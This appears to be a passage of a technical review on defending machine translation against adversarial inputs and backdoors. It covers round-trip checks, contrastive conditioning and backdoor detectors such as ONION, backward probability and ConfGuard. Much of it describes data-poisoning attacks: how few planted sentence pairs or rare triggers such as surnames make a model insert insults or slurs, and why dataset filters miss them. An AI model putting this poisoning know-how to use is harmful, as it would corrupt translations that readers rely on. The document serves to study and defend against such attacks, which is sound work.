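A live filter therefore has to identify the translation that differs from the rest. One way is to use the median distance instead of the largest. The distances in this table are invented, and each row has two replacements for each of three source words.

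| Situation | First word | Second word | Third word | Largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original mistranslated, any change removes the error | 11, 12 | 12, 10 | 13, 12 | 13 | 12 |
| One variant mistranslated | 1, 2 | 14, 1 | 0, 2 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Original mistranslated because of its second word | 0, 1 | 12, 13 | 1, 0 | 13 | 1 |

The median separates the top row from the middle one, but it misses the bottom row, which is what a word-replacement attack might look like. If the error depends on one carefully chosen word, changing any other word leaves the error in place. The filter can still detect that both replacements for the second word changed the translation by a similar amount. If the two resulting translations also resemble each other, the original translation is probably the outlier. This check requires at least two replacements per word, and the filter has to replace verbs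 and adverbs too, since an attacker is not limited to nouns and adjectives.

No published test shows how well such a filter would work against adversarial examples. Guerreiro and colleagues found that slightly disturbing a model removed most of its hallucinations, which gives some reason for optimism. But hallucinations are gross failures, and an attacker can look for an error that survives small changes.

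Comparing structures can also miss errors in which the translation should change but does not. In October 2020, a user reported that Google Translate gave exactly the same Chinese translation for two English sentences, one saying that Biden had just won the election and the other that he had lost it. Structure-invariant testing would have found nothing wrong, because the structures matched perfectly. A filter could also check for such errors by replacing a word with its opposite and flagging the source if the translation stays the same.

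The method used by He and colleagues needed 2,012 translations for 200 sentences, or about nine extra per sentence. A customer who pays by the character would pay roughly ten times as much. Google's service took 1,417 seconds for the whole set, about seven seconds per original sentence, and Bing's took 870. Parsing and the other steps added little more than a minute. An operator running its own model could translate much faster, at around 20 sentences per second on a single graphics card of the time. The extra time and money are acceptable for a court document but would add up if a social network checked every post.

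### Translating back into the source language

Round trips need only one extra translation. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses them to measure attacks, because the old reference translation is no longer a fair standard once an attack has changed the meaning of the source. In one of the paper's Chinese examples, replacing words in the source lowered the BLEU score against the old reference from 39.20 to 2.86, although the system had translated the new wording reasonably well.

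Let f be the forward model under attack and g a backward model. A source x comes back as x̂ = g(f(x)), and its altered version x′ comes back as x̂′ = g(f(x′)). The adversarial effect is

E(x, x′) = sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)

where sim is a similarity score, in this case BLEU. The altered source counts as an adversarial example if E is at least α, a threshold between 0 and 1. It must also be close to the original, and the original must itself translate well and come back well.

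The method compares each text with its own back-translation, so it needs no reference translation for the altered source. It also handles the election example, because the sentence that says Biden lost would come back saying that he won, and the reversal would be visible in the source language.

A live detector can't calculate E because it receives only x′, not the unaltered x. It has to flag a text when sim(x′, x̂′) falls below a fixed threshold, but ordinary texts also change a lot in a round trip. With the stronger of two Chinese–English models, unaltered Chinese sentences averaged 62.1 BLEU after the round trip, ranging from 51.1 to 70.9 across the test sets. English sentences averaged 61.9 through German and 57.6 through Russian.

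Zhang and colleagues used their own models to develop adversarial Chinese sentences, translated them with the online services Baidu and Bing, and then translated the results back with their own backward model. Altering the sentences lowered the average BLEU from 41.8 to between 16.9 and 20.0 for Baidu, and from 38.2 to between 14.7 and 17.6 for Bing.

This looks promising for a detector, but the test was favourable. The attack replaced 20% of the words and searched for the replacements that most reduced the round-trip score, so its sentences were bound to do badly on a round-trip check. A different attack, such as removing one "not", might barely change the score. The averages also don't show how much the scores of altered and unaltered sentences overlap.

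### Finding out which model made the error

Errors by the backward model can also cause a low round-trip score. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by further training their backward models on test data. For Chinese, they used the same test sets from which they built the attacks, but a defender cannot train on messages that have not arrived yet.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, found that the problem still remained. They add a second round trip that starts from the translation, y′ = f(x′). If y′ changes little when translated into the source language and back, the backward model has probably preserved its meaning, and the error more likely comes from the forward model.

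They express both losses relative to the unaltered text. With y as the original target sentence and ŷ = f(g(y)), the two quantities are

d_src = [sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)] / sim(x, x̂)

d_tgt = [sim(y, ŷ) − sim(y′, ŷ′)] / sim(y, ŷ)

where ŷ′ = f(g(y′)). The altered source counts as an adversarial example for the forward model if d_src > β and d_tgt < γ, where β and γ are thresholds.

The paper's two printed examples show how this works. In one, the original Chinese sentence means that the Aegis is a huge warship, and the alteration changes "huge" to "light". In the other, "this approach is reasonable" becomes a sentence with an idiom that literally means "seeking truth from facts". The paper gives no scores for these sentences, so the scores below use a simple measure, the share of Chinese characters or English words that two sentences of equal length have in common in the same order. They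 assume that the unaltered texts come back unchanged, as the Chinese warship sentence does in the paper.

| Step | Warship sentence | Approach sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered source x′ | 神盾舰是一艘轻便的战船 | 这种做法比较实事求是 |
| Translation y′ | Aegis is a light warship | this approach is more practical |
| Back into Chinese, x̂′ | 神盾舰是一艘巨大的战船 ("huge") | 这种做法是比较实际的 ("practical") |
| Similarity of x′ and x̂′ | 9 of 11 characters = 0.82 | 7 of 10 characters = 0.70 |
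| d_src | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Into English again, ŷ′ | Aegis is a huge warship | this approach is more practical |
| Similarity of y′ and ŷ′ | 4 of 5 words = 0.80 | 5 of 5 words = 1.00 |
| d_tgt | 0.20 | 0 |

With both thresholds at 0.1, a single round trip would report both sentences as successful attacks. The second round trip rules out the warship sentence because its d_tgt is 0.20, above the threshold. The forward model had correctly produced "light", and the backward model changed it to "huge". In the other example, the English came back unchanged, so the test attributes the error to the forward model.

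That verdict is debatable. The idiom can also describe a realistic, down-to-earth attitude, so "practical" is a loose but defensible translation. The second round trip shows only that the backward model preserved the word "practical", not that it was the wrong choice.

In Lai and colleagues' training data, the second condition removed about 23% of the Chinese–English examples that had passed the first, 12% of the English–German ones and 11% of the English–French ones. The remaining examples harmed translation more. On one Chinese–English test set, the attacked model averaged 11.2 BLEU on the examples selected by a single round trip and 8.0 on those that also passed the second condition at its strictest setting.

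Lai and colleagues used the method to select training examples for more robust models, not to screen messages. In a live detector, it would add two translations per text and could remove some false alarms. But it can't find attacks that the first round trip missed, and it wrongly dismisses some that the first round trip caught. If both models make mistakes, or the forward model makes a new mistake in the final translation, d_tgt can be high and the test clears a text that the forward model mistranslated.

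### Attacks on classifiers that a round trip undoes

There is more direct evidence that round trips disrupt attacks on text classifiers. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six published attacks on a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They then translated the altered English reviews into Spanish, German or French and back, and ran the classifier again. On average, over 66% of the successful examples stopped working after a round trip through at least one of the three languages.

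This count is generous, because a defender who uses one language doesn't know in advance which of the three would work. When Bhandari and Chen tested one of the attacks, TextFooler, against one language at a time, about half of its examples appear to have survived translation into each language and back. Requiring two or three languages to agree lowered the share of defeated attacks further.

A detector based on this result would flag a text whenever its label changes after the round trip. The reported figures omit how often unaltered reviews change label, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Attackers can also build examples that remain adversarial after a round trip.

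The result does not apply directly to translation. With a classifier, translation removes the harmful wording before the classifier reads the text. In an ordinary round-trip check on a translation, however, the attacked model translates the harmful wording before anything can remove it. A defender could instead paraphrase the source by translating it into a third language and back with a different system, then give the paraphrase to the main translator. If the main translator's versions of the source and the paraphrase differ in meaning, the original wording may be responsible, although the paraphrase can also introduce errors. This is a form of re-translation that changes the whole sentence at once.

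### Errors that come back correct

A round trip misses a translation error when the backward model reverses it. For example, a system might translate the German "Der Zug fällt eventuell aus" as "The train will eventually be cancelled", although "eventuell" means "possibly". If the backward model has learned the same false pairing, it turns "eventually" back into "eventuell". The German text comes back word for word and gets a perfect score, even though the English is wrong. A second round trip would not help, because the English sentence would also come back unchanged.

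Developers often train both translation directions on the same sentence pairs, so the forward and backward models could plausibly share errors. In data poisoning, a planted pair with a wrong translation can cause the same error in both models. A backward model from another developer, trained on other data, is safer. The same applies when the defender uses the backward model only to calculate how probable the source is given the translation, a method that researchers have proposed against backdoors.

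The backward model can also repair an error it does not share, because it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Oksanen (2026) demonstrated this in *INVAR-Agri* with operator manuals for farm machinery. He trained a small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, to translate one manufacturer's manuals back into English. He then planted errors in manuals translated into up to 24 languages. The errors changed a number or unit, removed a negation or condition, replaced a word with its opposite, or weakened "must" to "should" or "may".

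The trained model scored higher on translation quality than its untrained version, but it concealed many errors that the untrained version had left visible, most often the weakened obligations. Manuals reuse a lot of text, and 69% and 42% of the text units in the two test manuals also appeared word for word in the training manuals. A model trained on many copies of a safety instruction containing "must" can restore that word even when the translation it is given has "should".

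This casts doubt on the usual remedy for backward errors, which is to train the backward model on the kind of text it will check. Such training can improve the model's translations but make them less reliable as a check. The experiment used a small model and one manufacturer's manuals, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but contracts, package leaflets and official forms also repeat standard sentences and may be affected too.

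Oksanen also reviews earlier evidence. One study found that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could still translate back perfectly into the original, and that BLEU scores for forward and round-trip translations were almost uncorrelated. Later measures based on meaning worked well for ranking whole systems but were still weak for single sentences, which are what a detector has to judge.

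Back-translation does not hide every error. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) planted errors in human translations of COVID-19 texts and translated them back into English with Google Translate. Omissions and altered meanings still lowered the agreement between the source and the back-translation more than spelling mistakes did, so the process cannot have hidden all of them. A whole missing sentence is harder for a backward model to restore than a missing word, unless the model has memorized the document. Back-translation should therefore catch the hidden-sentence attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues more reliably than a shift in tone, though nobody appears to have measured this.

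### Correct translations that come back different

The opposite failure happens when a sentence has several correct translations, or when the target language leaves out a distinction that the source makes. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the English sentence "She is a doctor" correctly becomes "O bir doktor", which can come back as "He is a doctor". Both translations are correct for the text each model received, but the round trip changes a fact because the backward model has to pick a gender that the Turkish doesn't specify.

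Re-translation also produces false alarms, and He and colleagues name three main sources of them in their method. Some variants make no sense, as when "on the way" becomes "on the fact". The parser sometimes gets the structure wrong. And a sentence can have correct translations with different structures, such as one meaning "10 years from now" and another meaning "after 10 years".

Changing a word can also settle an ambiguity. A translator into German will probably read "bank" as a financial institution in "We met at the old bank", but the riverside is correct in "We met at the muddy bank". A detector that compares the two translations word by word would find a large change, even though the new wording justifies it.

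Translating the unaltered source several times can help estimate how much variation is normal. If a system gives three different but acceptable translations of the same source, a fourth version after a small edit is weak evidence of a problem. Allowing for this variation protects ambiguous sentences from false alarms, but it also makes it harder to detect an attacker who chooses an ambiguous sentence and steers the system towards the wrong reading.

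### Language models as judges

Newer methods often use a language model to compare meanings instead of counting matching words. The model can detect that "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" mean the same thing, and that "won" and "lost" do not.

Ki and colleagues compare the source with its back-translation by asking questions about both. A language model extracts facts from the English source, and a second model discards those that the source does not support. About three facts per sentence remain, and another language model writes questions from them. It answers each question once from the source and once from the back-translation. The score is the average similarity of the two sets of answers, and a user can also look at the questions whose answers differ. A wrong dose may change one of three answers even if it changes only one word in a sentence of twenty.

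The answers agreed less when the planted errors were more serious. Measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.815 when the translation contained only spelling mistakes and 0.496 when its meaning had been altered. Because translations with only spelling mistakes still scored well below 1, a strict threshold would flag many harmless ones.

The choice of questions also affects whether an error is found. Suppose a translation drops "not" from "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". A model that reads the faulty version may still answer "alcohol" when asked what the patient must not take with the medicine, because the question supplies the missing negation. Asking directly whether alcohol is allowed would reveal the error. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) tests question-based evaluation of longer passages. It reports that some questions don't target the error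 or even repeat it, and that the answering model sometimes gets the answer wrong.

Other recent work uses language models to translate in both directions. The benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) has each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, in separate requests so that it can't copy the original. This leaves two English texts to compare, which the benchmark treats as a task that recent models perform reliably. It acknowledges that the result mixes forward and backward translation quality. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes the same limitation for document editing, where a model makes a change and then reverses it. Using one model in both directions also makes shared errors more likely, which a better judge can't correct.

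When Oksanen had a separate model compare the back-translation with the English manual, it missed weakened obligations. A judge given only these two texts cannot detect a weakened obligation if the backward model has already restored "must".

People can also make the comparison themselves. In one user study that Oksanen cites, English speakers decided whether Spanish translations were safe to share, and back-translations improved their decisions more than any other kind of feedback. In another, with 52 users, back-translations raised confidence but not the quality of the translations. The users in both studies could read the source text. In an attack, the attacker may be the one who can read it, while the victim sees only the translation and depends on an automatic comparison.

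## Finding triggers in poisoned translation models

The detectors described so far look for texts on which an untampered model fails. A model with a backdoor translates normally except when a text contains the attacker's trigger, so a quality test won't reveal the backdoor unless one of the test sentences happens to contain that trigger.

### How a few sentence pairs create a backdoor

A translation model learns from examples which words of one language correspond to which words of another. A few wrong examples make little difference if a phrase appears thousands of times with the right translation, but they may be most of the examples of a rare phrase.

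Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, measured how few poisoned sentence pairs are enough to manipulate a translation system. They trained German–English systems on about 200,000 sentence pairs and planted pairs that were correct except for one word. Some had "stop refugees" in place of "help refugees", and others had "illegal immigrants" in place of "immigrants". With 32 planted pairs, or 0.016% of the data, the systems produced the malicious translation for at least 65% of the test sentences that contained the trigger.

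Xu and colleagues report success rates above 50% at poisoning rates as low as 0.006% for systems trained on tens of millions of pairs. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison 1,800 pairs out of 30 million. Developers collect much of their training text automatically from the web, so an attacker with a few bilingual websites could plausibly supply that many.

The results for the smaller systems come from training data with no correct examples of the trigger phrase. When the researchers added 16 correct pairs for "immigrants", the attack needed about twice as many planted pairs to succeed 80% of the time. The names of new products and rising politicians are therefore easier targets than common words.

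Standard quality scores did not reveal the poisoning. BLEU on a general test set stayed about the same however many pairs the researchers planted. It rose on sentences about immigrants, probably because the planted pairs were otherwise good translations on the same subject. A developer who judges data sources by their effect on BLEU could therefore trust a poisoned one.

An attacker can also plant text in the target language alone. Developers often enlarge their training data through back-translation, in which they collect such text and use a backward model to translate it into the source language. The attack in *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) exploits the tendency of backward models to leave out words. If the backward model omits a planted insult, the insult appears only in the target side of the training pair, and the new model learns to add it. Because the developer's own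 software creates the bad pair, a filter that checks only pairs collected from the web won't examine it.

### From nonsense tokens to ordinary names

Early backdoors often used meaningless tokens as triggers, which ONION was designed to find. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, tried less conspicuous triggers, including synonyms and a change of verb tense, on an English–German model. When triggered, the model added a fixed German sentence to the translation. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* used an ordinary surname, which the model replaced with an insult.

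| Work | Trigger | Change in the translation | Planted share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | A phrase or word about refugees or immigrants | One word replaced or added | 0.016% | at least 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | Invisible characters, a word chosen to fit the context, or a rare tense | A fixed sentence added | over 0.6% | over 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | A rare synonym | A fixed sentence added | over 0.6% | 73% |
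| *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* | A surname | One word replaced | 0.02% | 90% |

In the three successful attacks by Chen and colleagues, BLEU on clean text fell by less than 0.2 points. Their experiments on film reviews also show why attackers tend to choose rare features. A common tense is a less noticeable trigger, but many clean sentences also contain it, which weakens its link with the malicious output. When they switched from a rare tense to the present perfect, the success rate fell by about 10% on IMDb, where 44% of the reviews use that tense. The success rate hardly changed on SST-5, where only 5.3% of the reviews use it.

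This trade-off helps a defender who looks for rare words or constructions, but a surname can be rare in the training data and still look normal in a sentence. ONION detected between 1.1% and 2.1% of the triggers on the two translation datasets in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*.

The 0.02% in the table corresponds to about 900 of 4.5 million sentence pairs. The resulting model also produced the insult for 88% of 1,000 real, unaltered tweets that contained the surname. An alarm about such a backdoor is therefore evidence against whoever supplied the training data or the model, but not evidence about the intentions of the person who wrote the message.

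A backdoor can also cut a translation short. In another experiment with the same surname, the model learned to produce its end marker when it reached the name. The tweets averaged 22 tokens and their translations only 8. A third version made the model produce an unrelated sentence, but it worked on at most 53% of the tweets.

Blocking known triggers is not a reliable defence, because a backdoor can respond to words that never appeared in the planted pairs. In one experiment that planted three surnames with the same ending, 12 other words with that ending also set off the backdoor. Tripling the number of planted pairs raised this to 58 words.

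### Screening sentence pairs before training

Developers already filter the text they collect, mainly to remove sentence pairs that are not translations of each other. Xu and colleagues tested whether such a filter would also stop poisoned pairs. They embedded sentence pairs in copies of bilingual news pages and ran Bitextor, a program that extracts translations from websites, with a strict quality filter. The process kept 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones, so as a detector it would catch about 65% of poisoned pairs but also wrongly flag about 58% of clean ones.

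The results are worse for languages with little training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested two common filters on poisoned Malay–Javanese data. One checks whether each sentence is in the expected language. The other, LASER, converts both sentences in a pair into vectors and measures their similarity. Each filter discarded the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores, so random selection would have discarded about 20% of the poisoned pairs.

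| How the poisoned pairs were made | Discarded by the language check | Discarded by LASER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trigger and malicious word inserted at random | 24% | 9% |
| Translation of one word replaced | 0.2% | 3% |
| Sentence pair from other languages | 49% | under 0.1% |

Only the language check on pairs from other languages was clearly better than chance. LASER kept almost all the poisoned pairs, which means it scored them higher than much of the clean data. Web-collected text in these languages contains many bad translations, and a good translation with one wrong word looks better than most of them. Randomly inserted words sometimes even raised the LASER-based score in low-resource language pairs.

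A screening method needs to look for wrongly matched words rather than poor sentences. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 defence that searches the training data for unusual word matches, using a language model and a word-alignment tool, which links each source word to its translation. If "helfen" is linked to "help" in thousands of sentence pairs and to "stop" in 30, those 30 are worth checking. For a new name, however, there may be no correct pairs to compare the planted ones with. Many languages also lack the good language models this approach needs.

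A developer can also weaken a backdoor without finding it. Xu and colleagues suggest adding verified translations of phrases that attackers are likely to target. They also trained models on poisoned data and then on clean data, after which the attack on "immigrants" succeeded at most 3% of the time on average, and almost never in most settings.

The lowest rates need careful interpretation because models that had seen four or fewer correct examples often failed to produce the word "immigrants" at all. Earlier work on text classifiers also found that some backdoors survive further training, but the attackers in that work had designed the backdoor to survive, unlike the attackers in the translation experiment.

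### Poison that crosses into other languages

Many translation systems use one model for all their languages, so a backdoor planted in one language pair can affect another. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models for English and five Asian languages on nearly 99 million sentence pairs. They planted 1,024 poisoned pairs in the Malay–Javanese data and then tested translation from Indonesian into English.

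The backdoor worked in 13% to 20% of the Indonesian–English tests, depending on the method, although the attackers had not touched any data for that language pair. Malay and Indonesian share many words, and the model seems to have learned to associate the trigger with the malicious output regardless of the language. Planting more poisoned sentence pairs made the attack more successful in Malay–Javanese but had little effect in Indonesian–English.

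When the trigger was a Tamil word, the backdoor worked in about 90% of Tamil–Javanese tests and about 62% of tests from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never worked from English into Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so the trigger does not occur in texts in the other languages. The risk of transfer is therefore greatest among related languages that share a script.

A developer who carefully checks the Indonesian–English data can still end up with a poisoned translator for that language pair. Human checks of the output may not help either. Native speakers rated 50 translations into Malay and 50 into Indonesian on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average quality fell by only 0.1 points for Malay and 0.3 for Indonesian. Only one speaker rated each language. The models also covered only six languages, so the extent of the problem in systems with hundreds of languages is unknown.

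### Deleting words and comparing translations

If a poisoned model is already in use, a defender can check each incoming text for a trigger. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) developed two detectors for this in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*. One makes a small change to the source text and measures how much the meaning of the translation changes.

One version deletes each source word in turn, as ONION does, but compares the resulting translations instead of the perplexity of the source. With f as the translation model, the score of a source x is

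score(x) = the largest distance between f(x) and f(x without word i), over all words i

A high score means that one word has a large effect on the translation. Another version of the detector paraphrases the whole source and compares the translations of the original and the paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also disrupt a trigger that is a sentence structure.

The paper compares translations using BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their vectors in a language model. BERTScore measures similarity and is highest for identical texts, although the paper calls it a distance. Used directly in the formula, it would flag the texts whose translations changed least. Using 1 − BERTScore instead corrects this. If deleting a trigger lowers the similarity to 0.2, the distance is 0.8, while a deletion that leaves the similarity at 0.9 gives a distance of 0.1.

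Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite test. They randomly change parts of the source and flag it if the output hardly changes. The two tests are compatible because removing the trigger makes the malicious output disappear, while changing other words leaves it in place. However, Chen and colleagues describe their method for classifiers and give only preliminary results for simple triggers.

Neither test works well for a backdoor that changes a single word. Suppose the model replaces a particular surname with an insult. Deleting that surname removes the insult, but deleting any other surname would also remove one word from the translation. If the defender instead changes the rest of the sentence, the rest of the translation changes normally. Replacing the surname with several others would be more informative, since a translation model should copy most of them unchanged.

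### Using a backward model

The second detector of Sun and colleagues uses a backward model to calculate how probable the source is given the translation. Unlike a round-trip test, it does not need to generate a back-translation. If x′ is the altered source, y the translation of x and y′ the translation of x′, the score is

score(x) = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / length of x

Suppose a ten-token source about train times contains a trigger, and the translation is an unrelated insult. The log-probability of the source given that insult is very low, say −60. Without the trigger, the model translates the sentence normally, and the log-probability rises to −13. The score is |−60 + 13| / 10 = 4.7. For a clean source with log-probabilities of −12 and −13, the score is only 0.1.

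The researchers introduced this detector partly for chatbots, which can give different valid answers to nearly identical questions. In their example, a chatbot answers "what's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John". Each answer makes its question about equally probable, so the backward score stays low. The same property should reduce false alarms when a translation system chooses between two valid wordings.

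The detector should also handle rare names better than ONION, because a backward model can usually copy them from the translation.

Sun and colleagues tested both detectors against four kinds of attack. The first inserted meaningless tokens, the second used a particular sentence structure, and the third used combinations of synonyms. The fourth, called triggerless, used natural sentences with no added trigger. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate on IWSLT, a set of translated talks.

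| Attack | ONION | Word deletion | Paraphrase | Backward probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserted tokens | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.01 |
| Sentence structure | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.06 | 0.93 / 0.04 |
| Synonyms | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.04 |
| Triggerless | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.78 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.12 |

All the methods worked against inserted tokens. Against the other attacks, ONION did about as well as flagging half of all texts at random, which would give 0.50 / 0.50. Backward probability was the best method throughout. Its results were similar on the larger WMT dataset, with detection rates of 0.90 to 0.98 and false-alarm rates of 0.02 to 0.14.

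ONION examines only the source, so its scores for clean sentences do not depend on which attack poisoned the translation model. Yet its false-alarm rate rises from 0.04 under one attack to 0.48 under another, most likely because the researchers set a new threshold for each attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect and would have to choose one threshold for all of them. The table does not show how any of the methods would perform with a single threshold.

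### Would it detect one changed word?

The attacks in this test were unusually easy for a backward model to detect. Every poisoned translation was the same four-token text, unrelated to the source. A third of the models' training data was also poisoned, whereas the attack on the surname needed only 0.02%.

A subtle backdoor leaves most of the translation intact. Suppose the model correctly translates a ten-token German sentence about immigrants, except that it adds "illegal". The source has no German word for "illegal", so the backward model assigns the source a lower probability. If the log-probability falls from −13 to −18, and the altered source without the trigger has a log-probability of −13, the score is 0.5. This is higher than the clean sentence's 0.1, but far below 4.7.

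The score also shrinks as the source gets longer. In a 40-token sentence, the same difference of 5 gives only 0.125, which is almost the same as the clean score. A defender could look for the largest drop at a single token instead of averaging over the sentence, although a loose but correct translation could cause a similar drop. Replacing a surname with an insult would probably be easier to detect than adding an adjective, because nothing else in the translation would help the backward model predict the surname.

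The published results show that backward probability detects translations unrelated to the source, but not that it detects a changed word. Changing a word is the more realistic aim for an attacker who wants readers to believe the translation.

The method also depends on a backward model that the attacker has not poisoned. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on the clean part of their data. But a developer with enough clean data to train a good backward model could train the translator on the same data. The detector is therefore most useful to someone who receives a finished translation model from an outside supplier and has a separate, trusted dataset.

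The amount of computation is another obstacle. Deleting each word of a 25-word source in turn requires 25 extra translations, and the backward model must then score all 26 pairs. Paraphrasing the source once requires much less computation.

### Runs of near-certain tokens in language models

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a detector for language models that needs no extra translations or second model. It relies on how often a malicious output occurs in training. If 10% of 10,000 training examples share the same malicious output and the model trains on the data three times, that output occurs 3,000 times, while each clean example occurs only three times. The model therefore learns to reproduce the malicious text with near certainty, whereas ordinary text often has several plausible continuations.

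ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. If the probability is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter, and otherwise it resets the counter to zero. When the counter exceeds ten, ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model. To run it, the user needs only these token probabilities.

The tests of ConfGuard covered multiple-choice questions and chat, but not translation. The malicious outputs were a web link, a piece of web page code and a command to download a harmful program. When the output was the command, ConfGuard detected an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of attacks on the three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, and its average false-alarm rates were 1.7% to 7.8%. ONION detected an average of 3.9% to 19.5% of the same attacks. ConfGuard added about 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

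It was less reliable on CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the false-alarm rate averaged 18.6% and reached 60% for one combination of trigger and output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on this dataset or similar material and therefore gave its normal answers with very high confidence. Detection on this dataset was also poor when only a small share of the training data was poisoned.

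The same kind of false alarm could occur in translation. A model that has memorized standard contract clauses or Bible verses may translate them with near certainty for many tokens in a row.

ConfGuard would also miss many of the translation backdoors described above. The four-token output used by Sun and colleagues is too short to push the counter past ten. A replaced word affects only one or a few tokens, and a truncated translation may differ from a normal one only in its early end marker. ConfGuard has a better chance of detecting the fixed sentence that Chen and colleagues' attack adds, if the sentence is long enough.

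CleanGen, a 2024 method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, may be better suited to single words. It compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a second, clean model assign to each token, and replaces the token if the difference is too large. In a poisoned translation, "illegal" might have a high probability under the suspect model and a very low one under the clean model. To use CleanGen as a detector, the researchers measured how much its replacements changed the meaning of the output. Its average detection rates on Llama ranged from 71% to 94%, but its false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 54%.

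In translation, a single replaced word may hardly change the overall similarity, so a defender could instead flag individual large differences in probability. But two clean translation models also differ in word choice, and CleanGen needs a trusted model with the same token vocabulary as the suspicious one.

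## Checking the translation against the source

An attack on a translation system matters only if it changes the translation, so the harm must appear there, even when the source is an ordinary sentence that no source check could flag. In the 2017 case, the Arabic greeting was harmless and its translation, "attack them", was grammatical, so someone could find the error only by comparing the two.

A careful reader of both languages could spot almost any successful attack by comparing the translation with the source. An automatic detector that makes the same comparison fails if it misinterprets the source in the same way as the translation system. The comparison also cannot show whether someone caused an error deliberately, but readers should be warned about a wrong translation in either case.

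### Missing content

The simplest check for omissions is the length ratio, the number of words in the translation divided by the number in the source. Take this 25-word English source, whose second sentence has five words:

"The council will repair the bridge next week, and drivers should use the northern road until the work is finished. That road is often flooded."

| German translation | Words | Length ratio |
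|---|---:|---:|
| Complete: "Die Gemeinde repariert nächste Woche die Brücke, und Autofahrer sollten bis zum Abschluss der Arbeiten die nördliche Straße benutzen. Diese Straße ist oft überflutet." | 24 | 0.96 |
| The same without its second sentence | 19 | 0.76 |
| Complete but concise: "Nächste Woche repariert die Gemeinde die Brücke. Autofahrer sollten währenddessen die oft überflutete nördliche Straße benutzen." | 16 | 0.64 |

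Dropping the warning about flooding lowers the ratio by 0.20. The concise translation keeps the warning, as "the often flooded northern road", but its ratio is even lower, so any threshold that catches the omission also flags this correct translation.

Real attacks can change the length ratio even less. In the hidden-sentence attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues, the news sentences averaged 26 or 27 tokens, and the shortest hidden sentence and its joining word added about four more. Omitting those from the translation shortens it by only about 13%.

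Word alignment shows which source words are missing from the translation, rather than how many. The detector looks for several neighbouring source words that the alignment tool could not link to the translation. In the example, "often" and "flooded" have no counterpart in the 19-word translation. "Road" is less clear, because the tool may link it to the "Straße" that translates "northern road". Correct translations also leave words unlinked when they rephrase the source, for example by translating "until the work is finished" as "währenddessen" (meanwhile).

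Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, proposed a method called contrastive conditioning. If a translation leaves out part of the source, it should be a better translation of the source without that part. The method tests this in four steps:

1. Parse the source and list the phrases that could be missing. Each must be an unbroken run of words, form a complete branch of the grammatical tree and contain a content word, such as a noun, main verb, adjective or number.
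2. Delete one of these phrases from the source.
3. Use a translation model to calculate how probable the existing translation is, first given the full source and then given the shortened one.
4. If the translation is more probable given the shortened source, report the deleted phrase as missing. Repeat for the other phrases.

The score is the translation's average log-probability per token, as in the output log-probability signal. But here the defender can calculate it with any suitable translation model, without access to the system that produced the translation.

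In the bridge example, suppose that each German word is one token, that the end marker is another, and that the model assigns the following invented probabilities. Each word with a counterpart in the source gets 0.7. Without a counterpart, each word of "nächste Woche" gets 0.01 and each word of the second sentence gets 0.05. After the 19-word translation, the end marker gets 0.02 when the model has the full source, because a sentence is still untranslated. It gets 0.9 when nothing remains to be translated.

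| Translation | Source given to the model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Second sentence missing | Full | −0.53 |
| Second sentence missing | Without "That road is often flooded" | −0.34 |
| Second sentence missing | Without "next week" | −0.96 |
| Complete, 24 words | Full | −0.35 |
| Complete, 24 words | Without "That road is often flooded" | −0.87 |

Deleting the second sentence raises the score of the faulty translation and lowers that of the complete one, so the method reports an omission only where there is one. Deleting "next week" lowers the score because the translation contains "nächste Woche". The method checks only whether the score rises, so a long text does not hide the omission as it would with a fixed threshold. However, all the evidence in this example comes from the end marker, so a program that leaves that marker out of the score would miss the omission.

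Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on news translations in which professional raters had marked the errors. In English–German, it found 19% of the sentences with omissions, and 22% of the sentences it flagged had one. In Chinese–English, it found 62%, and 26% of the flagged sentences had one. A quality estimation model trained on artificial omissions was right more often when it flagged a sentence (40% and 50%) but found only 6% and 9% of the omissions. That model had done well on artificial errors, so a detector's results on planted omissions can be misleading.

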